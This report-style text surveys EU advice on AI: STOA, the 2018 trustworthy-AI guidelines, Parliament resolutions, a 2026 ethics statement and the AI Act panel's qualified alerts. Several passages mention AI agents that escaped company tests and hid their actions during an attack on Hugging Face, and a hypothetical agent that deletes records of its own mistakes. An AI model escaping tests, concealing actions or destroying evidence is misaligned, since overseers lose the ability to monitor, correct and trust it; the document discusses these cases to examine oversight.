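STOA's members decided on 19 December 2019 to create a Centre for Artificial Intelligence, and launched it at a workshop in Brussels the following month. *STOA establishes a centre of dialogue and expertise on AI* (Boucher, 2020) describes the centre's programme of studies and public events on what AI can and cannot do, and on AI's ethical, legal, economic and social effects. In February 2020, STOA's members put AI and other disruptive technologies first among their priorities.

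The International Advisory Board came later that year. Twenty-one people from universities, international organisations, companies and think tanks had agreed to join by November 2020. They were to advise STOA on the direction of its work, especially on AI, and put it in touch with more experts. STOA's members kept the right to decide what it did, so the board had a much weaker position than the UN Scientific Panel, whose members choose the subjects of their own briefs.

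Neither the Centre nor the board appears to be active today. STOA set up the board to run only until the end of the 2020–2024 term. The Centre was still working in October 2022, when *STOA releases its second series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Lekaviciute, 2022) announced a joint project with the OECD's network of parliamentarians. But STOA's *AI-related activities*, a web page written after the AI Act took effect in August 2024, mentions neither of them. STOA now says that the web page aims to contribute to "the quality and coherence of discussion and policy-making", the same words it once used for the Centre. No announcement of a closure has surfaced, so STOA may have stopped using the Centre's name while continuing the studies and events.

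### What the advisers said about the draft AI Act

The board's best-documented contribution is a meeting with STOA's members on 24 June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. *STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Boucher and Pierer, 2021) summarises the discussion without attributing points to individuals. The participants welcomed the proposal but found many weaknesses in it. The table compares six of their criticisms with the Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

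| Criticism in June 2021 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The focus on specific applications could leave out general-purpose AI | Developers of general-purpose models have duties of their own |
| A list of techniques defines AI, and it will soon be out of date | A general definition replaces the list |
| A list of uses decides what counts as high-risk | The list remains, and the Commission can update it |
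| The authorities need a group of experts for technically complex matters | The AI Act scientific panel advises them |
| The ban on manipulation covers only intentional manipulation | The ban also covers systems that have this effect without the intention |
| Companies that assess their own systems have a conflict of interest | Most developers of high-risk systems still do so |

Lawmakers changed the text in the direction the participants wanted on four of these six points, though the meeting may not have caused the changes. The Commission had already said it would set up an expert group, and ChatGPT's arrival in November 2022 made general-purpose AI hard for lawmakers to ignore. But Parliament had heard about the gap at the meeting, well over a year earlier. The participants also warned that many low-risk uses, such as choosing which posts a person sees, could together do as much harm as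 a high-risk one. The Act still sorts systems one by one, which is poorly suited to that problem.

STOA's own media service, the European Science-Media Hub, rates STOA's influence more highly. Its *STOA’s key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament’s legislative term* (2024) credits STOA with "feeding the discussions" that prepared the AI Act. This is plausible, but demonstrating influence would require tracing a particular amendment to a particular piece of advice.

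### Studies on ethics, biometrics, liability and weapons

STOA ordered several studies on AI before lawmakers began negotiating the Act. STOA's *AI Repository* (2021) lists *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* (June 2020), by the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe. She treated the use of AI in public services as a social experiment, and from this worked out what public bodies owe the people affected. A city that lets software decide who receives a benefit, for example, is testing it on residents without knowing all the effects in advance. Her main policy option was for officials and suppliers to record their ethical decisions systematically before using a system, so that an auditor could later find out what they had considered and who had approved it.

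She used conceptual analysis, so she could show what a careful authority ought to do but not whether such records prevent harm. Six years later, the UN Scientific Panel found that few governance instruments measure whether anything has become safer, a criticism that also applies to record-keeping.

STOA's *AI Repository* (2022) includes a December 2021 study of biometrics by the legal scholars Gloria González Fuster and Michalina Nadolna Peeters. Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as the shape of a face or a way of walking. They compared the draft AI Act with existing EU law to look for gaps, and found that the law concentrated on the use of such data to identify people. But a camera above an advertisement can estimate the age and mood of passers-by without identifying them, and its owner can use the result to manipulate or discriminate against them. They set out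 options for EU lawmakers to deal with such uses. The final Act bans systems that infer emotions only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

Parliament's policy departments, like STOA, order studies. In July 2025 one of them published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* by Andrea Bertolini, an Italian legal scholar, for the Committee on Legal Affairs. The Commission had announced in February that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove that a company was at fault. Bertolini recommended a stricter system, in which a single responsible operator of high-risk AI would have to compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. A patient injured by a diagnostic system would not need to find out whether the hospital, the manufacturer or the supplier of the training data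 had made the mistake.

MEPs asked the Commission to revive the directive, but in October 2026 it defended the withdrawal, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Parliament can order studies on liability, but it cannot revive the directive by itself.

Parliament has also commissioned advice on military AI, which the UN Scientific Panel may not cover. Its directorate for external policies published a study on the subject on 28 September 2026. The Cyprus News Agency's Πιτσιλλούδης (2026), in *Κινδύνους για τα ανθρώπινα δικαιώματα από τη χρήση ΤΝ σε στρατιωτικά συστήματα*, reports that the study describes the difficulties such systems create for human control, accountability and human rights, and proposes stronger EU oversight. MEPs choose their own topics, so they did not need a new mandate from governments to commission the study.

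### The special committee of 2020 to 2022

Parliament created its Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age in June 2020. Its 33 members were all MEPs, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired it. Parliament asked the committee to study how AI would affect the EU's economy, including jobs, health, transport and defence. It also asked the committee to compare other countries' approaches and propose common goals for the EU. The committee could not amend laws, which remained the job of the permanent committees. Parliament gave it 12 months, then six more.

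The committee invited experts as witnesses to hearings on subjects such as health, the labour market and the environment, where they answered questions from MEPs. The experts did not write the conclusions. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted the report, and the other members then proposed amendments. The last amendment in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) is number 1,108. A reader of the finished text therefore can't tell which passages reflect expert evidence and which came from negotiation between the parties.

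The committee approved the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Agence Europe describes it as a plan for closing the EU's gap in AI by 2030 while protecting fundamental rights and democracy. Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

Much of the resolution is about competitiveness, and MEPs warned that the EU had fallen behind in the race for technological leadership. They also wrote that AI lets authorities and companies process information on a scale that makes mass surveillance possible and threatens privacy. They cited authoritarian governments that rank their citizens and large platforms that use AI to learn more about their users. Parliament had gone further in October 2021 in a separate resolution on policing, which asked for a permanent ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces.

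In the resolution, MEPs' clearest concern about human oversight was research into weapons that could act without it. They also worried about how hard it would be for countries to agree on minimum standards for responsible AI. They did not foresee AI agents breaking out of a company's tests, but few people outside AI safety research were discussing this at the time.

The committee may have had its most lasting effect through its members. Tudorache went on to lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act together with Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. Tudorache could use what he had learned at 18 months of hearings directly, without relying on a report that nobody was obliged to read.

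### Following the AI Act after its adoption

Voss's draft had asked for a well-funded mechanism to supervise the enforcement of AI laws across the EU. The AI Office now does part of that work, and a group of MEPs monitors how the Commission and national authorities apply the AI Act. Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties, which had led the work on the Act, formed the group in 2024. Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP from the liberal group, became its co-chairs.

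Similar groups follow other EU laws. The European Parliament's *Subject files* describes the group on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December 2025 its members questioned Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen about enforcement, and its chair reported to the full committee the next month.

A joint group like this gives experienced MEPs regular contact with the officials who enforce a law, but it cannot give those officials instructions. It also gets much of its information from the institution it is meant to check. An outside specialist could tell the members whether the AI Office's account of a dangerous model is complete, but the group has no scientific panel of its own.

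### The resolution of 12 November 2026

Parliament addressed AI and democracy again in a resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The majority was smaller than in May 2022, and the resolution is not binding, as Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes.

The text began as a draft by the Greek MEP Emmanouil Kefalogiannis in the Committee on Constitutional Affairs, which discussed it with members of national parliaments on 14 April 2026. The European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026) lists a possible international convention on AI among the topics. The draft programme, the European Parliament's *The institutional aspects of Artificial Intelligence in the context of European integration* (2026), names Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Scientific Panel's secretariat, as the main speaker, although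 he had not yet confirmed. Here too, politicians invited a specialist to speak and then wrote the text themselves.

MEPs accepted that AI could help to prepare and evaluate EU laws. They insisted that people oversee its use in the EU's institutions, and that it must not replace political responsibility or produce purely automated political decisions (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026)). Presumably, an official could use AI to summarise 10,000 consultation responses, but a minister could not defend a decision by saying that the software had made it. This idea of oversight is narrower than the UN Scientific Panel's, which also covers whether anyone can stop an AI agent and reverse what it has done.

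MEPs also asked for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and with the EU in a leading role, on technologies that affect global security and society. Several MEPs had compared AI to nuclear weapons in a debate on 22 October. Soares reports that speakers in the debate broadly supported working with other countries, including the United States and China, but disagreed over how far governments should regulate AI and how much responsibility companies should bear. McNamara told his colleagues that "we have to start talking to people that we don't agree with".

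The UN Advisory Body had already concluded in 2024 that the nuclear model suits AI poorly, partly because AI has no counterpart to uranium. An agreement could still copy other parts of the nuclear regime, such as regular reviews or help for countries that accept limits. The demand is therefore best read more as a statement of how serious MEPs think the danger is than as a design for a treaty.

Most of the other demands also require action by others. MEPs want to add new rights to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including protection of a person's identity and likeness, and "algorithmic transparency", which means clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. Every member state would have to agree to change the Charter.

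Parliament could create the proposed "European Parliament AI observatory" by itself. This administrative unit would support the committees, check what AI laws have achieved once in force, and study how AI affects democracy and the balance of power between the EU's institutions. The resolution calls for it to be budget-neutral, so Parliament would have to take the staff or money from other work.

The observatory would complement STOA, which mainly looks ahead to new technologies. It would not give Parliament a counterpart to the UN Scientific Panel, because it would be staffed by officials who serve the committees, while the panel is made up of outside scientists who choose their own questions. A small budget for independent evaluations might make the observatory more useful, since officials without technical skills or access to AI models would have to rely on what the Commission and companies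 tell them.

### Should politicians steer their own experts?

The case for STOA's arrangement is that politicians get answers to questions they have. They probably also listen more carefully to advice they have asked for. STOA's advisers discussed the AI Act when lawmakers could still change it, whereas experts who set their own agenda may write an excellent report on a subject that no parliament is about to decide. The MEPs who order a study also answer to voters for their choice, and they do so in public meetings. Ehler, STOA's chair, called it a "think tank" in which MEPs can learn together, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

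The same control lets a majority avoid unwelcome questions. If STOA's members vote down a proposal to study the risks of a technology that their governments subsidise, the contractor has no right to study it on its own initiative. Researchers who hope to win the next contract also have a reason to stay on good terms with the client. No evidence has emerged that this has softened a study on AI, and Bertolini's study is a mild counterexample, since he recommended stricter rules than the directive that MEPs wanted back. But such influence would be hard to detect, because it would mostly keep studies from being commissioned.

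It makes sense for MEPs to set the questions when they are writing a law, because they know roughly what they need to find out. But they are worse placed to notice a danger that has not yet reached politics. The UN Scientific Panel's members could decide for themselves to write about the attack on Hugging Face, and they published their brief about two months after the companies disclosed it. For STOA to do the same, an MEP would have had to recognise that the incident was important, propose a study and persuade the other members to order it.

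STOA's advisory board was part of a remedy, since its members could raise general-purpose AI in 2021 even though the Commission's proposal had largely ignored it. Parliament could revive the board and let its members publish a warning without asking STOA first. MEPs would still decide which studies to pay for and how to respond to any warning.

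## What did the European Commission's expert groups recommend, and what did Parliament take up?

The EU's 2018 expert group set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and in 2020 Parliament asked the Commission to turn nearly all of them into law. The AI Act of 2024 made most of them binding, but only for high-risk systems, and left the wellbeing of society and the environment largely to voluntary action by companies. In November 2026, a smaller ethics group and the Commission's scientific advisers urged the EU not to weaken these rules and to take more care with AI that acts on its own.

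### Who sat in the expert group of 2018?

The Commission opened its call for applications on 9 March 2018 and gave candidates one month to apply (European Commission, 2018). It wanted the group to support the EU's AI strategy, which was economic as well as ethical. The *Call for applications for the selection of members* mentions climate change and health, but also "major business opportunities for European industry".

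On 14 June 2018, the European Commission announced the 52 members of its expert group on AI (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). About 500 people and organisations had applied. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Its members included Mark Coeckelbergh, who now sits on the UN Scientific Panel, and Virginia Dignum, who has since criticised that panel.

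Some members served in a personal capacity, but others represented an organisation, which the UN Scientific Panel does not allow. AlgorithmWatch, for example, held an institutional seat and sent Lorena Jaume-Palasí to fill it. The companies with people in the group included Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and BMW, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*.

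MEPs later asked about this mix. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, reported that the group finished with 50 experts, of whom 23 came from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Industry had no majority, but it held nearly four times as many seats as civil society. The balance was probably similar at the start, because the Commission tried to replace departing members with people of a similar profile.

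### The seven requirements

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for comment in December 2018. The experts later merged the draft's ten requirements into seven, and the final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019. Ó Fathaigh (2019) noted in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that UNESCO and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, were studying the same subject at the time.

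The experts call AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. They left the law to lawmakers and wrote seven requirements for the rest:

1. **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed choices about an AI system and can supervise it.
2. **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, resists attack and has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. **Privacy and data governance:** developers protect personal data and check the quality of the data they use.
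4. **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with AI, and someone can trace and explain its decisions.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and works for people with disabilities.
6. **Societal and environmental wellbeing:** developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
7. **Accountability:** outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can seek redress.

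The draft listed robustness and safety as separate requirements. *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called both "particularly important". The experts later merged the two headings but kept both ideas.

The guidelines were voluntary. For companies that chose to follow them, the experts added a list of questions for checking a system. They began testing the list with companies on 26 June 2019 and published the finished version in July 2020.

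### What would human oversight of a hiring tool involve?

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to rank 2,000 applicants for 50 jobs. Under the guidelines, the chain would first study how the software could affect applicants' fundamental rights. Software trained on the chain's past hiring may rank women lower if managers used to prefer men. The chain would also tell applicants about the software and have a person decide whom to reject. Its recruiters would need to understand the ranking well enough to challenge it.

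The experts described three ways to organise human oversight. With a human "in the loop", a recruiter could intervene in every decision, although the experts thought this neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a human "on the loop", a recruiter monitors the system as it runs, and might compare the rejection rates of men and women each week and suspend the tool if they diverge. A human "in command" decides whether and how to use the system, so managers might let it sort applications but not reject anyone.

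The experts added that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing it needs. An employer that lets software reject applicants without human review should therefore test it much more thoroughly before using it than one that only uses it to sort applications.

The 2020 list asks whether overseers have been trained and whether they can safely stop the system. A company could truthfully answer yes to both questions and still have weak oversight. DG Humana, an American non-profit institute, gives the example of an imaginary housing office clerk who has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each. The clerk may move any name but cannot see how the software produced its reasons. The guidelines set no minimum for the time or information an overseer needs, and the company assesses its own answers.

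### Did industry use the group for "ethics washing"?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, attacked the guidelines on the day they came out. In *Ethics Washing made in Europe*, an article for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, he wrote that he and a machine-learning expert from the retailer Zalando had spent months drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included autonomous weapons, social scoring by the state and AI that people can no longer understand and control.

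According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä asked him to drop the phrase "non-negotiable", and many industry representatives then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The final text discusses several of these uses as "critical concerns" without recommending bans. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, shared Metzinger's disappointment. Late in the process, he and Metzinger had drafted text together that the group did not include.

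Metzinger also told European university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. He wanted universities to take the debate away from industry.

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, instead presents the guidelines as part of "a continuous journey towards an appropriate governance framework for AI" in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). The experts had written that they did not intend the guidelines to replace or discourage regulation. Despite his critical headline, Metzinger called the guidelines the best text on the subject in the world. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, he said he still thought Europe's basic idea of ethical AI was exactly right.

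The second report is better evidence against the view that the group existed only to prevent regulation. On 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the experts published policy and investment recommendations that included an EU ban on using AI to score people on a mass scale. They also favoured risk-based governance and a thorough survey of existing EU laws, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*.

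Later events support both sides. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines, so the ethical debate did not prevent a law, though nobody can tell whether it delayed one. The Act adopts only one of the three red lines that Metzinger described, a ban on social scoring, which covers companies as well as governments. It does not apply to military AI, and it does not ban AI that people cannot control.

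His account of how the wording changed is plausible, since a bloc of 23 does not need a majority in a group that looks for text everyone can accept, but it comes from only one participant. The guidelines do not record who objected to what, and members could support the framework as a whole while disagreeing with particular statements. Readers also cannot tell from the UN Scientific Panel's "broad consensus" who disagreed with which statements.

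### What did Parliament ask for in 2020?

On 20 October 2020, Parliament adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish social democrat, had drafted it. Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law and attached a complete draft regulation as a model.

The MEPs turned most of the experts' ideas into duties for anyone who develops, sells or uses high-risk AI. They went further than the experts on oversight, asking for "full human oversight at any time" and a way for people to regain full control when necessary by altering or halting the technology.

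The table follows each requirement from the voluntary guidelines to the Act.

| Requirement of 2019 | Parliament's draft law of 2020 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Full oversight at any time, with a way to regain control | Binding for high-risk systems: trained people must be able to override or stop them |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding for high-risk AI | Binding for high-risk systems, including protection against cyberattacks |
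| Privacy and data governance | Binding, with limits on biometric recognition | Binding rules on the quality of data; privacy remains mainly a matter for older EU law |
| Transparency | Binding for high-risk AI | Binding for high-risk systems; providers must also make sure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Binding ban on bias and discrimination | Partly binding: developers of high-risk systems must look for bias in their data |
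| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Binding for high-risk AI | Mostly voluntary, through codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Binding, with a right to redress | Binding records and documentation, and a right to complain, but no rules on compensation |

In June 2023, when Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, it tried to extend the experts' seven requirements beyond high-risk AI. MEPs added an article under which everyone covered by the Act would make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, which matched the requirements but left out accountability. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council dropped the article and put all seven in the preamble, which describes them as non-binding. The guidelines therefore remain largely voluntary for companies whose AI is not high-risk, as they were in 2019.

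The experts' influence is easier to trace than that of most advisers, because the Act's preamble names them and its main duties for high-risk systems resemble their list. Two of them, Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, were disappointed by the White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission outlined its plans for a law. They explained why in Der Tagesspiegel, but praised the paper for keeping trustworthiness as an ideal.

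Hiring software counts as high-risk, so most of these duties are now compulsory for the supermarket chain. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that it is using the software. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the part the software played. But the first step in the guidelines, a study of the effects on fundamental rights, is compulsory mainly for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers, so a private supermarket chain can skip it.

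### Who are the European Group on Ethics?

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is older and smaller than the 2018 group. The Commission set it up in 1991 as a panel on the ethics of biotechnology and widened its task to all of science and technology in 1997.

The current rules are in *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156*, which the European Commission amended in 2024. The 2021 text allows up to 15 members, all serving in a personal capacity, so no company can hold a seat. Candidates answer an open call and submit a declaration of interests. A committee of three assesses them, and the President of the Commission appoints members for terms of up to three years, with a limit of three terms. Members receive expenses but no pay.

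The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Contact us* page listed 11 members in October 2026, mostly philosophers, lawyers and specialists in medical ethics. One, Maria do Céu Patrão Neves, is a former MEP. The chair is Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist whom Ursula von der Leyen reappointed in February 2025, according to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics*.

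The ethics group's members look for consensus but can decide by simple majority. Anyone who votes against a text or abstains may attach a signed explanation, so readers can learn more about disagreements than they can from the UN Scientific Panel, whose members choose between signing and refusing. The ethics group has less freedom than the UN panel to choose its subjects, because the Commission has to agree to any topic it suggests.

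The group was working on AI before the 2018 expert group was formed. The Commission published the group's first statement on AI the same day it opened the call for members of the 2018 expert group, and asked them to build on the statement. Jeroen van den Hoven, who wrote the statement according to his university, TU Delft, is also among the 11 members named in 2026.

### What the advisers recommended in November 2026

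The group published *The next phase of artificial intelligence* with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors on 16 November 2026. The Commission called the joint statement an unusual step. The scientific advisers work in fields from social psychology to network engineering. Seven of them had signed an earlier statement on AI in emergencies, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025).

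In the text published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the advisers argue that AI is exceptional in how fast it develops and how many parts of life it affects, and that the usual safeguards are not enough for it. They give the EU four main pieces of advice:

- **Keep the rules strong.** The EU should enforce the AI Act and related laws and not compromise them under outside pressure.
- **Match the pace to the danger.** Low-risk uses may advance quickly, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, oversight and safeguards.
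- **Evaluate AI independently.** Europe needs its own experts and test facilities, so that it does not rely on the companies and foreign actors that develop the systems.
- **Learn from failures.** Monitoring should continue after release, and organisations should report incidents and near misses and cooperate across borders.

The first recommendation is awkward for the Commission, which had proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and simplify others. The advisers describe safety and security as "absolute prerequisites" for developing and using AI, though they do not oppose innovation. On that view, a delay that helps companies prepare is acceptable only if it does not leave people less safe in the meantime.

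The third recommendation differs most clearly from the 2019 approach. The earlier experts gave companies a list of questions to ask themselves, but the new advisers want outsiders who can check the answers. This would be expensive because evaluators need computing power and staff who could earn more at an AI company. Evaluators would also need access to the models, which they would not get through European expertise alone.

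The advice on human agency is less precise. DG Humana asks whether the advice protects the operator of a system, the person overseeing the system or the person whose life the system affects. In the imaginary housing office, a rule that gives the clerk more time would help the clerk but would not give the applicant a way to correct a mistake. The EU would need to protect both, and the AI Act's right to an explanation is a modest start on protecting the applicant.

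Parliament could not have used this advice in its resolution on AI and democracy, which it adopted four days earlier. Under the 2021 decision, the ethics group's full opinions go to Parliament and the Council, but shorter statements such as this one only have to be published. An MEP would have to notice it and raise it in a committee. No report of Parliament acting on it had appeared by early December.

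### Loss of control in 2019 and in 2026

In 2019, the Commission's experts treated loss of control mainly as a distant possibility. Their guidelines covered "potential longer-term concerns" after the passages on social scoring and autonomous weapons. The experts wrote that AI still worked in narrow fields and depended on engineers to specify its targets. In a footnote, they noted that some people worry about superintelligence and many others find it unrealistic. They recommended reassessing these concerns regularly, because the effects could be severe and nobody knew how the technology would develop.

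Their practical advice was more useful than this short passage suggests. The rule that less oversight calls for more testing applies well to today's AI agents. The question about a safe way to stop a system is also a good one, but being able to stop a system helps only if somebody notices the need to. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed early signs while its agents were hiding what they did.

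A year before the guidelines, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018) had come closer to this problem. It warned, without assuming superintelligence, that many systems, including software "bots", go into the world unsupervised and may do things that their designers or owners did not foresee.

The 2026 statement takes the same approach. Its summary singles out AI that is highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, though it does not use the term "loss of control". The UN Scientific Panel worries about the same properties. A regulator can check whether an agent may spend money without approval, or whether a company can restore files the agent deletes, without first deciding whether machines will outsmart people. The advisers also connect these properties to the pace of development, which the 2019 experts did not.

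The two texts differ partly because the experts wrote in 2019, before chatbots were widely used. But at least one member, Metzinger, already wanted to deal with uncontrollable AI, though his red line on it was deleted.

Parliament's 2020 draft law contained the most direct legal duty of all these texts, because it would have required that people be able to regain control of the AI. The AI Act has a weaker version, which requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system. Whether that duty applies depends mainly on what people use the AI for, such as hiring or policing, so it would not by itself cover an agent that a company is testing on hacking tasks.

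## How can the AI Act's scientific panel warn about a dangerous model?

The AI Act's scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose AI model may be dangerous to the EU as a whole. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members must vote for the alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. No alert had become public by early December 2026, but by then the panel had helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from tests.

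The alert is part of the separate rules that Parliament and the Council wrote into the Act for general-purpose models. Neither the EU expert group of 2018 nor the UN Scientific Panel received a comparable power.

### Who may sit on the panel?

Article 68 of the AI Act created the panel but left the details to the European Commission, which set them out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The Commission appoints the members. It also decides how many there are, up to 60, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It filled all 60 places on 1 June 2026.

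Candidates applied through an open call in the summer of 2025. The European Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and for expertise in subjects such as model evaluation, cybersecurity or measuring computing power. The regulation also lets the Commission choose specialists in fundamental rights and equality. Most of the members work at universities.

During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule would exclude the four members of the UN Scientific Panel who work for large American technology companies. It does not exclude former employees of AI companies, nor does it clearly exclude someone whose employer, such as a research institute, is paid by an AI company to test models. But members must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as a conflict, including those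 of close relatives. The panel's secretariat must publish these declarations, which the UN has not done for its own panel.

The panel should have at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply. At least four fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries. The list published by the European Commission has 60 members, and 49 of them do, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has a member and seven have three, while Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members include nationals of the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Ukraine. One of the two Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the UN's panel. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is under-represented.

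Members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and the Commission can renew their terms. They recommend a chair and vice-chair from among themselves, and the Commission appoints them. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland and Nicolas Moës of Belgium.

The Commission pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office has requested. It does not seem to pay them for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, so they have no financial incentive to prepare one.

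### What may trigger an alert?

The European Commission's *Article 90* gives two grounds for an alert. The first is that the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The members have to name a model and describe a risk, so a general fear that AI is becoming dangerous is not enough. The risk must also matter to the EU as a whole, which would probably rule out a fault that affects only one company's customers in one city.

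The second ground is that a model appears to meet the conditions for "systemic risk" in Article 51 of the Act. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. Ten thousand chips that each perform a million billion calculations a second would reach that number in just under 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model that took less computing power if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account factors such as its size and number of users. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. This ground could become more important as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, because more of those models would fall below the threshold.

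On either ground, the members need a reason for suspicion but not proof. An alert must name a contact at the company and state the facts and the members' reasons. They can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves. They send the alert through a secure channel, where they can later correct or withdraw it.

### What can the AI Office do with an alert?

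The AI Office can respond with increasing severity by requesting documents and information from the company, evaluating the model, or demanding that the company reduce the risk. The Commission may appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. In the most serious cases, it can order the company to take the model off the market. It can also fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide yearly sales.

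The AI Office has to inform the AI Board before it uses these powers. Three members of the panel then advise the Commission on the measures. If the AI Office decides not to use its powers, it closes the alert.

The Commission can use all these powers without an alert, but an alert requires the AI Office to decide within two weeks whether to use them. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information before it decides. The deadline applies only to that decision, and an evaluation could take months.

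### A hypothetical alert, from suspicion to decision

Suppose hospitals and banks across the EU use a company's AI agent for office work. Two universities publish tests in which the agent deletes the records of its own mistakes. A panel member repeats the tests and gets the same result. She suspects that a hospital could not find out what the agent had done to its patients' files.

A panel member who suspects a model is dangerous could first try to see the company's test results. The panel cannot demand these from the company, so she would need the Commission's help. The Commission would have to appoint a rapporteur, a member who takes charge of a task, and at least 20 of the 60 members would have to authorise the request. The AI Office would then have two weeks to decide whether the request was necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Alternatively, the members could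 vote on an alert immediately and leave the AI Office to obtain the documents.

The table compares the two routes. The two-week limits for the AI Office's decisions come from the regulation, while the other times and the votes are invented.

| Time | If the members ask for documents first | If they vote immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | The member tells her colleagues about the tests | The member tells her colleagues about the tests |
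| Week 2 | 23 members authorise a request for documents | 35 members vote for an alert |
| Week 4 | The AI Office agrees, and the Commission sends the request | The AI Office decides whether to act |
| Week 7 | The company replies | |
| Week 9 | 41 members vote for an alert | |
| Week 11 | The AI Office decides whether to act | |

On the slower route, the documents might show that, before the agent's release, the company's testers had seen it delete records. The AI Office would then have a strong reason to act. It could evaluate the model, confirm the fault and require the company to keep the records where the agent cannot change them. It could also restrict sales until the company had done so.

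But only the rapporteur and two other members may read the company's documents, and only for a limited time. A majority requires 31 members, so at least 28 of them would have to vote without having seen the documents. They would have to trust their colleagues' account, which confidentiality rules might keep short. The faster route makes more sense if the public evidence is already good or the danger is urgent, since the members need only a reasonable suspicion. The slower route is better if only the company has the evidence.

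### How does the advisory forum differ?

Companies and interest groups give their views through the advisory forum, which Article 67 of the Act created. The forum's five permanent members are the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the EU's cybersecurity agency and three organisations that write technical standards (FRA, 2026). The Commission chose the other 174 members from more than 700 applications. They come from civil society, universities and industry, including small companies, and serve for two years.

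The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole AI Act, while the panel concentrates on general-purpose models. Much of the forum's work concerns technical standards and problems in applying the rules. If a standard required companies to keep every record of an AI system for ten years, a small company could explain the cost, and a privacy group could object to how much personal data would be kept.

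Forum members with interests of their own are useful for this kind of work, but they would be badly placed to judge whether a competitor's model is dangerous. The Act lets only the panel send qualified alerts. A forum member who learns of a dangerous model can still tell the AI Office or a panel member, as anyone else can.

### What have the two bodies done so far?

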